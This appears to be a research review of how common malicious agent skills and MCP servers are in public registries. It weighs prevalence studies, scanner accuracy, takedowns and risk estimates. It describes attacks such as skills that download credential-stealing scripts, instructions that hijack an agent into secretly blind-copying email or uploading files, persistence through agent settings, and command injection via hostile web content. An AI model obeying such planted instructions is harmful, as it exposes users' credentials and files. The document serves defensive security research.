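Of the 98,380 skills, 157 (0.16 percent) were confirmed malicious. The earlier scan flagged 26.1 percent of skills, more than 160 times that rate, and classed 5.2 percent as likely malicious, more than 30 times that rate. The registries grew between the two crawls, but one month of growth can't explain the difference. Most of the gap arises because the earlier scan counted skills with suspicious features, while the later study counted only those confirmed to have been built to do harm.

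Running the skills was also not enough to identify the malicious ones. Reviewers rejected 605 of the 762 that had shown a warning sign, and most of those were harmless tools with security functions, such as password managers.

Liu and colleagues report 99.6 percent precision for the whole process, but they measured it on an easy test set. The malicious half consisted of skills the process had already confirmed, and the harmless half of skills that had matched no suspicious pattern. The set therefore lacked the borderline skills that are hardest to classify.

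### Data thieves, agent hijackers and one busy publisher

The team found two main types of attack, which rarely occurred together. It classed 110 of the 157 skills (70.1 percent) as Data Thieves, which download and run a script from elsewhere. Most of these also collect passwords or access keys. Another 16 (10.2 percent) are Agent Hijackers, whose written instructions override the agent's normal rules. Eight skills fit both types, and 23 fit neither.

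One hijacker was an email skill that told the agent to blind-copy messages to the attacker without asking or telling the user. Another skill, which fits neither type, was a near-perfect copy of a legitimate PowerPoint tool. The attacker had added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1 percent. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines. In the text, the publisher assured users that their credentials would never leave the machine, while the skill installed software from the attacker's server.

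Without this publisher, the count falls to 72 skills, or 0.07 percent of the total. The publisher's 85 skills were probably all Data Thieves, since 83 of them combined credential theft with a downloaded script. If so, removing them leaves only about 25 Data Thieves and 16 Agent Hijackers. The team's statistical tests for the split between the two types also treat the 85 near-copies as separate cases, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

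### What a 60-second run misses

A 60-second run would have missed an attack that waits for a certain date, runs only on a company's real servers, or stores something in one session and uses it in the next. Malware can also detect a test container and do nothing. The team blocked outgoing traffic, so if a skill had to fetch its harmful part from elsewhere, the test could record only the attempt.

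To estimate how many attacks they had missed, two of the researchers reread 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills that the team had not confirmed as malicious. They classified 1.9 percent as missed attacks, 4.9 percent as legitimate security tools, and 93.2 percent as skills with triggers that the test had not set off.

The missed attacks would add about 78 malicious skills and raise the prevalence to 0.24 percent. In an appendix, the team calls the dormant group "dormant malware". If that is right, the total is about 4,100 malicious skills, or 4 percent of the collection. This is hard to believe, because none of the three classes covers an ordinary skill that matched a pattern by accident, such as one that reads its own settings. Many of the "dormant" skills are probably harmless programs with a condition that the test did not meet.

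Attacks through written instructions are especially hard to confirm by running a skill, because they depend on whether the agent obeys. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), from Nanyang Technological University (NTU), Sichuan University, Nankai University and the company Digidations, had a language model write malicious skills and then ran them with a real coding agent for up to six minutes. Of the skills with malicious code, 94.5 percent worked as intended. The rate was 75.8 percent for skills that relied on instructions alone, even though that figure includes cases in which the agent noticed the attack and refused. Some of the failures may have been badly written attacks.

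### The campaign on ClawHub

Users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that suddenly became popular in the first half of 2026, get skills from a registry called ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that the number of listed skills nearly doubled in 91 days. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill there required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. On February 1, 2026, the company Koi Security disclosed a large coordinated attack on the registry, known as ClawHavoc.

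Security companies' estimates of the number of malicious skills vary. According to *ASTELD* (2026), Koi Security first found 341 among 2,857 skills (12 percent), and Bitdefender later found at least 824 among more than 10,700 (about 8 percent). Antiy counted 1,184 from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677.

The claim that the campaign made up about a fifth of ClawHub doesn't fit the reported sizes of the registry. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an NTU study, attributes the figure to Cisco, which in March 2026 put the campaign at over 800 skills. For 800 skills to be a fifth, the registry would have to hold only 4,000, and Bitdefender had already counted 824 in a registry more than twice that size. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub had over 30,000 skills by March, so 800 would have been under 3 percent. The figure of a fifth may combine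 a later count of malicious skills with an earlier size of the registry.

*MalSkillBench* examines 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, 607 of which (86.3 percent) used the same trick. Each offered an ordinary service but listed a fake prerequisite, often called "openclaw-agent", that the user or the agent had to download and run first. The download contained the malware, so the skill's own files could look almost normal. Only 12 of the 703 skills targeted the agent itself. One of these changed Claude Code's settings so that the attacker's code ran at the start of every session.

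Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills (81 percent). The collection method exaggerates this concentration, because the team started from public reports of attacks and then searched for other skills by the same accounts. For the same reason, the sample can't be used to estimate prevalence.

Counting skills also overstates the number of distinct attacks. *MalSkills*, from HUST and Ant Group, recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after it removed identical copies.

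Some published figures overstate the number of malicious skills. The survey *SoK* (2026) gives ClawHub a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8 percent, and Wang and colleagues write that the security company Snyk documented 1,467 malicious payloads there. These are probably the same result, since 1,467 is 36.8 percent of the 3,984 skills that Snyk examined. But according to *MalSkillBench*, Snyk confirmed only 76 malicious payloads, equal to 1.9 percent of the skills examined. The figure of 1,467 most likely covers every skill with some security problem.

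### Later counts

Wang and colleagues at HUST and Ant Group searched 150,108 skills from seven registries without running them. Their tool is designed to detect attacks spread over several files. In their example, a troubleshooting skill's instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle. A settings file copies the user's cloud credentials into the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks reasonable alone. The tool lists the sensitive operations in every file and links those that handle the same data, so it can trace the credentials to the upload.

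The tool flagged 620 skills, and the researchers confirmed 400 of them as malicious by hand, a precision of 65 percent. Its precision was 95 percent on the team's own test set, where half the skills were malicious.

In the University of Luxembourg study *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) used a small model to find the passages most likely to steer an agent and a stronger model to judge them. The researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills, found 131 malicious, and put another 80 in a separate class for openly offensive tools. They report 83 percent precision, which must be calculated on a different base, because 131 is 36 percent of 359.

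| Study | Skills examined | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | How the team confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | 8,126 (26.1%) | not attempted | |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) | running and reading |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 620 (0.4%) | 400 (0.27%) | reading |
| Etteib and colleagues | about 134,000 | 359 reviewed | 131 (0.10%) | reading |

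The three confirmed rates are close, although the teams used different methods and partly different registries. All three are minimums, because no team checked more than a small sample of the skills that the scanners had passed.

Confirmed cases can also be hard to verify again. The *MalSkills* team could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills from the January study. That study's published software detected six of the 57, perhaps because some of the attackers' servers had gone offline or because the software depends on its original setup. Other researchers therefore cannot check most of the 157 cases themselves.

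### How well scanners do

Guo and colleagues tested 12 versions of skill scanners on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they generated themselves, and on 4,000 popular harmless ones. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches.

| Scanner | Recall on all 3,944 | Recall on the 703 from ClawHub | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | about 96% | 937 |
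| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

The ClawHub figure for Sentry covers the 675 skills with the four most common behaviors. VirusTotal did well on the ClawHub skills because most of them delivered known malware. It caught 99.3 percent of the skills that delivered known malware but only 9.1 percent of those that stole credentials directly. A team that tested scanners only on the ClawHub skills would have ranked VirusTotal near the top.

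High recall is also less useful when malicious skills are rare. Sentry's scanner wrongly flagged 23 percent of the harmless skills. In a registry of 100,000 skills with 160 malicious ones, it would catch about 157 and raise some 23,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged skill in 100 would be malicious. The false alarm rate might be somewhat lower in practice, because the harmless test skills were ClawHub's most downloaded, and popular skills tend to do more, which could trigger more false alarms. VirusTotal's count of four false alarms is probably too low, because ClawHub screens skills with VirusTotal and the harmless test skills had already passed.

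Scanners also disagree because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69 percent of cases. ClawHub itself labeled 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky capabilities, flagged 75 percent of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the malicious ones. A registry that combined these two scanners' results into one score would mix measurements of different things.

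### Harmless skills with dangerous powers

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Maliciousness* that asking only whether a skill is malicious misses most of the danger. The team, from Purdue University and the companies Metano Labs and VulNow, scanned 6,309 skills in July and August 2026. Their scanner scored each skill separately for malicious intent and for the reach of its powers.

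The scanner flagged 338 skills (5.4 percent) as malicious or suspicious. About seven in ten of all the scanned skills could take at least one sensitive action, and half showed signs that they could run system commands. Among the skills with the greatest reach, 315 showed signs of malice and 1,306 did not. According to Pandey and colleagues, installing a skill gives it no new privileges, but it lets the skill direct an agent that already has the user's privileges. An outsider who manipulates the agent can exploit a benign skill, much as attackers can combine harmless MCP tools.

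The figures have limitations. A language model produced the verdicts, Metano Labs makes the scanner, and the human review of the flagged skills was unfinished. When the team rescanned 89 skills, 16 percent of the verdicts changed. The team also ran nearly every skill, and only 11 of the 336 skills that reading or running marked as a threat were marked by both methods. A high reach score doesn't show that a skill has excessive powers, since a tool that uploads reports has to read files and use the network.

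A skill written in good faith is dangerous only if an attacker can exploit it. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) at NTU and Nankai University scanned all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 for unintentional flaws. Half of the skills whose software libraries the team could check used a library version with a known flaw, but an agent's input could reach the flawed part in only 3.0 percent of those. Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but more serious. The team confirmed 315 skills (0.6 percent) in which an agent's input could run as a command, and it exploited 21 of the 22 flaws it tried in a test environment.

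It then gave a live agent 200 of the flagged skills, along with outside content that contained an attacker's instructions. The attack worked in 48.5 percent of cases, but it reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0 percent. In the other successful attacks, the agent copied the attacker's text into the command that starts the skill. For example, a travel skill might ask the agent to fill in a city, and a hostile web page could supply a system command instead. The computer would run that command before the skill started.

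This attack would still work if a registry removed every malicious skill and repaired every faulty one, because the weakness is in how the agent builds commands. The skill format does little to help. Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but the list approves those tools in advance and does not restrict the skill to them. Pandey and colleagues found such a list in only 770 of the 6,061 skills they could check, and 59 percent of the lists left out something the skill could do.

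## Reporting the findings and combining them with attack tests

Several of the research teams sent the stores their lists of flagged items, and some looked again later to see which were no longer listed. These outcomes are the closest thing the studies have to an outside check on their judgments.

| Team | What it reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 2,587 GPTs to OpenAI, and findings to other stores such as Poe's owner, Quora | 1,643 GPTs (63.5%) gone when the team submitted its paper |
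| Liu and colleagues | 157 malicious skills to two registries | 147 gone at submission, all 157 later |
| Li and Gao | Mixed-up tool calls to Cursor, leaked access tokens to MCP.so | Cursor called the fault a functional issue; MCP.so never replied, but the working tokens disappeared |
| Zhang and colleagues | Results of their app tests to the platforms | Awaiting further discussion |

Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua did not contact the developers of the apps they tested, because they had no practical way to reach them and think the platforms are better placed to fix the problem. That is reasonable for faults the platforms cause, such as plugins attached by default. It is less convincing for apps that aren't limited to their subject, because only the developer knows what the app is supposed to do.

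### What a removal proves

Of the 2,587 reported GPTs, 1,643 disappeared, and the reports probably caused most of these removals. Apps also disappear for other reasons. During HUST's crawl, 5,462 of the 786,036 apps vanished, only about 132 of them probably for policy violations. At the crawl's overall rate, about 18 of the reported GPTs would have disappeared. The Beijing and Southern California team found that 2,294 of the 10,000 most popular GPTs on its list were no longer public. At that higher rate, about 590 of the reported GPTs would have disappeared.

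The comparison is not quite fair because the reported GPTs were not ordinary ones, and OpenAI's own checks might have removed many of them anyway. A better test would compare them with similar GPTs that HUST had flagged but not yet reported, but Hou and colleagues describe no such group. Leaving harmful apps online for an experiment would be hard to justify, but a team could send its reports in batches and compare the batches.

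Even a removal that OpenAI made in response to a report doesn't prove the app was malicious. Only 733 apps on the GPT Store had been flagged by both of HUST's text detectors. Even if OpenAI removed all 733, at least 910 of the 1,643 removed apps had some other problem, such as collecting undeclared data or breaking a rule. The 944 GPTs that remained are just as hard to interpret, since OpenAI may have judged them acceptable or may not have reviewed them yet.

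The sandbox logs and the two reviewers' agreement are better evidence that the 157 skills were malicious than the removal of all of them. Liu and colleagues treat the removal as independent confirmation that they had classified the skills correctly, arguing that registry operators can consult download logs, user complaints and an author's history. But they also describe both registries as having no central vetting, and they had given the operators evidence for each case. A registry loses almost nothing by delisting one skill out of tens of thousands, so it might accept a mistaken report as readily as a correct one. The operators also made fewer than 157 separate decisions if they handled the 85 skills from one publisher together.

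Removal also leaves some users exposed. Liu and colleagues write that the skills were "removed or deindexed", and a registry that only indexes GitHub projects can delist a skill while its files stay on GitHub. Delisting does not delete installed copies either. The team points out that users had spent about three months with no way to tell these skills from safe ones.

Private sharing causes a similar problem for LLM apps. Hou and colleagues' detectors flagged 287 apps for malicious intent in 227 workspaces, which only a particular group of users can open. Twenty-four of the workspaces had at least two such apps. Cleaning up the public store would not affect these apps. In July 2024, FlowGPT stopped letting developers create apps for selected users, which removed one way of hiding apps that HUST had demonstrated, but nothing indicates that HUST's work prompted the change.

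### Mass shutdowns and China's new rules

Sometimes a company removes every app at once. ByteDance closed the user-made agents in Doubao on July 15, 2026, citing "product adjustment", according to Ma and Zhang (2026), *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*. A commentator they interviewed suggested that ByteDance and Alibaba, which did the same, wanted to prevent abuse by third parties and spend less on a feature with little commercial value.

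A team that had reported ten Doubao agents in June and checked again in August would have found all ten gone, whether or not ByteDance had read the report. The retirement of custom GPTs will soon remove any of HUST's 944 remaining GPTs that are still online. A removal rate therefore needs a date and, preferably, a reason for each removal.

China's rules on humanlike AI, which took effect on the day of the shutdowns, could change how companion chatbots behave, but they do not address most of the problems that the researchers counted, such as Actions that collect too much data and hostile MCP servers. The rules cover services that offer people in China sustained emotional interaction by imitating a human personality, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, and they must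 remind users that they are talking to an AI. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

Guidelines on AI agents from May 8, 2026 are more relevant. Three Chinese government bodies issued them jointly, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation. Four of the provisions bear on the research:

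- Regulators should develop security standards for the whole life of an agent, tighten the management of extension tools, and explore a system for sharing warnings about the agent supply chain.
- Agents in sensitive sectors face measures such as registration with the authorities, testing and product recalls.
- For everyday entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform governance and industry self-regulation.
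- Regulators should explore registration platforms that would record an agent's identity, abilities and developer.

Unlike delisting, a recall could in principle reach copies that people have already installed. But most of the apps in the Chinese crawls were for learning, entertainment or office tasks, so they would probably fall under the lighter regime. The platforms would remain responsible for finding harmful apps, and outside researchers would still be useful to them. The registration platforms could make it easier to notice when someone takes over an abandoned listing, though so far the guidelines only propose exploring such platforms.

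China's regulators also publish counts. The first phase of a campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million illegal items, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly AI bulletin. Prevalence can't be calculated from these totals without knowing how many products the regulator examined. "Non-compliant" is a broad term, so the 14,000 are not comparable with HUST's malicious apps.

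### Multiplying prevalence by attack success

Estimating a user's risk requires both laboratory attacks and a census of the registry. Laboratory attacks on a single model measure how often it follows a hostile input that researchers give it, and the census measures how often a user could come across such an input.

Suppose that a share *p* of servers is hostile, that an attack by a hostile server succeeds with probability *s*, and that a user installs *n* servers at random. The chance of at least one successful attack is

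1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

When *p* is small, this is close to n × p × s.

Li and Gao measured both parts. They collected 67,057 servers and found 18 with suspicious tool descriptions, so *p* is 0.027 percent. Someone who installs ten servers at random has about a 0.27 percent chance of getting at least one of the 18. In their tests, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 75 percent of the time, averaged over the hosts, models and attack goals. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.20 percent, or about one user in 500.

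The choice of model changes the result by a factor of more than two. With the 40 percent success rate for GPT-4o, the risk is 0.11 percent, and with the 98 percent rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 0.26 percent. The way the servers are counted matters even more:

| Assumption about the servers | Share hostile | At least one among ten installs | Successful attack, at a 75% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
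| 18 hostile among the 67,057 collected | 0.027% | 0.27% | 0.20% |
| 18 hostile among the roughly 31,058 scanned | 0.058% | 0.58% | 0.44% |
| None hostile among the 31,058, upper limit | 0.010% | 0.10% | 0.07% |

The second row uses a better denominator, the 31,058 servers from which Li and Gao's scanner managed to extract tools.

None of the 18 was clearly written to harm users, so the third row covers the possibility that none was hostile. In that case, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.01 percent. The real limit is somewhat higher because some servers appear in more than one registry.

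The same calculation gives a much higher figure for agent skills. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, so ten random installs would include at least one about 1.6 percent of the time. Excluding the 85 from a single publisher lowers this to about 0.7 percent. The attack success rate also matters less for skills, because most of the malicious ones carried out the theft with a downloaded script and did not depend entirely on persuading a model.

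### Why real exposure differs

The multiplication assumes that the hostile servers in the census resemble those in the attack tests, but in Li and Gao's study they did not. The researchers wrote test descriptions to steal files and credentials, while the 18 descriptions from the registries were mostly teaching examples. The 75 percent figure is at best a rough estimate of real attackers' success rate, because they might write better or worse descriptions than the researchers did.

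An attack success rate describes one attempt, but an installed server's description can enter the model's input in every conversation. If a model follows a malicious description 40 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it does so at least once in three attempts is 78 percent. Attempts are probably not independent, since a model that ignores a description once may keep ignoring it. Still, the difference between models that rarely follow such descriptions and models that often do should shrink as people keep using the server.

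People search for servers or skills that meet a need, and attackers plan for that. In Liu and colleagues' data, the busiest publisher imitated brands from 15 industries, including finance and healthcare. Someone looking for a skill for one of those brands was far more likely to find a malicious one than someone picking a skill at random. Conversely, a user who installs only well-known companies' servers probably faces a lower risk.

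Zhang and colleagues report that the 50 most popular apps accounted for between 46.59 and 72.76 percent of users on each platform they studied, so an average app in that group had roughly 0.9 to 1.5 percent of a platform's users. On Coze, where the team collected 187,115 apps, one app is 0.0005 percent of the listings. If the census weighted apps by their users, an average harmful app in the top 50 would count about 2,000 times as much.

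A usage-weighted exposure rate adds up the users of harmful items and divides by the users of all items. Stores could calculate it easily from their own logs. Outside researchers have to rely on public counters, which are often rounded, missing or open to manipulation.

A detector's errors change *p* directly. The true number of harmful items is the number flagged times the detector's precision, divided by its recall. VirusTotal caught 21.6 percent of the malicious skills in a mixed test set. If a registry had the same mix of malicious skills, VirusTotal alone would catch fewer than a quarter of them. Correcting for recall can't turn a low count into a reliable total, because recall on known attacks is weak evidence of recall on undiscovered ones.

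**User decisions.** A person may notice a strange request and refuse it, which would lower the risk by an unknown amount.

### Problems that only one kind of study finds

Tests of a single model can't detect failures by developers or stores. For example, MCP.so's submission page offered a sample configuration meant for GitHub's own server, which needs an access token. Some developers misunderstood the sample and pasted in their own tokens, even though their servers had nothing to do with GitHub. A better model would not have prevented the leak, which Li and Gao found by searching the listings.

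The count also suggested an easy fix, since the registry could change the sample or reject any submission containing a token. Counts similarly help set priorities when they show that one publisher is responsible for half of the malicious skills, or that a platform attaches an unneeded plugin by default.

Attack tests find weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. Li and Gao found that none of four popular hosts checked whether a tool still existed before calling it. After a user removed a server, the earlier conversation could still mention its tools, so the model might pick one of them. The host would then try to call it, and when the call failed, the model could choose the wrong tool instead. This fault is in the host, so a complete list of servers would not reveal it.

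The Tsinghua tests of live apps found a similar contrast, as 17 apps did a malicious task when asked plainly and 178 did when the request was reworded. Most of the difference comes from weaknesses that a determined attacker could exploit but an ordinary user would never encounter.

An agent can also read malicious instructions outside any store, such as in an email or on a web page, and registry censuses don't include these. For this kind of attack, researchers know something about *s* and almost nothing about *p*.

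### Whether low prevalence is reassuring

The low counts are arguably reassuring. Three teams using different methods confirmed 0.10 to 0.27 percent of the agent skills they checked as malicious, and two large scans of MCP servers found no description clearly written to harm users. On these figures, a typical user is more likely to install something careless than something malicious. Low counts also make cleanup practical. A registry can have people read 157 skills, but reading the 26 percent of skills that an earlier scan flagged as vulnerable would take a huge amount of work for little benefit.

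Liu and colleagues interpret the same low numbers as a sign that the threat is at an early stage. They rated 77.7 percent of the malicious skills as intermediate in sophistication and only 6.4 percent as advanced. They compare this with browser extensions around 2012, about two years before advanced attackers began to target them at scale. They also argue that attacks will spread quickly because writing a malicious skill takes little more expertise than writing a phishing email.

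The comparison with browser extensions is weak. The team's data come from a single month, and the team found no relationship between a skill's registry number, which roughly indicates when it was listed, and its sophistication. The data therefore don't show attackers becoming more skilled over time. The argument about low cost is much stronger, and events soon supported it.

Liu and colleagues collected their sample of skills in January 2026. At the start of February, Koi Security disclosed the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub, a registry Liu's team had not covered. At the 12 percent rate Koi first found there, someone installing ten skills at random would have had about a 72 percent chance of getting at least one malicious skill, compared with a 1.6 percent chance at the rate in the January data.

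Prevalence can rise much faster than researchers can repeat a census, and a low figure for one registry doesn't guarantee a low figure for another. A census is still the best available evidence about the registry and month it covers. The attack success rate indicates how much damage to expect when a campaign arrives, which is a good reason to fix weaknesses that no attacker has used yet.

When Liu and colleagues checked again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times more skills than in January, but they have not reported how many of the new ones are malicious. Running the same behavioral tests on the larger collection would show whether the malicious share had stayed near 0.16 percent, but not how many attacks the tests miss.
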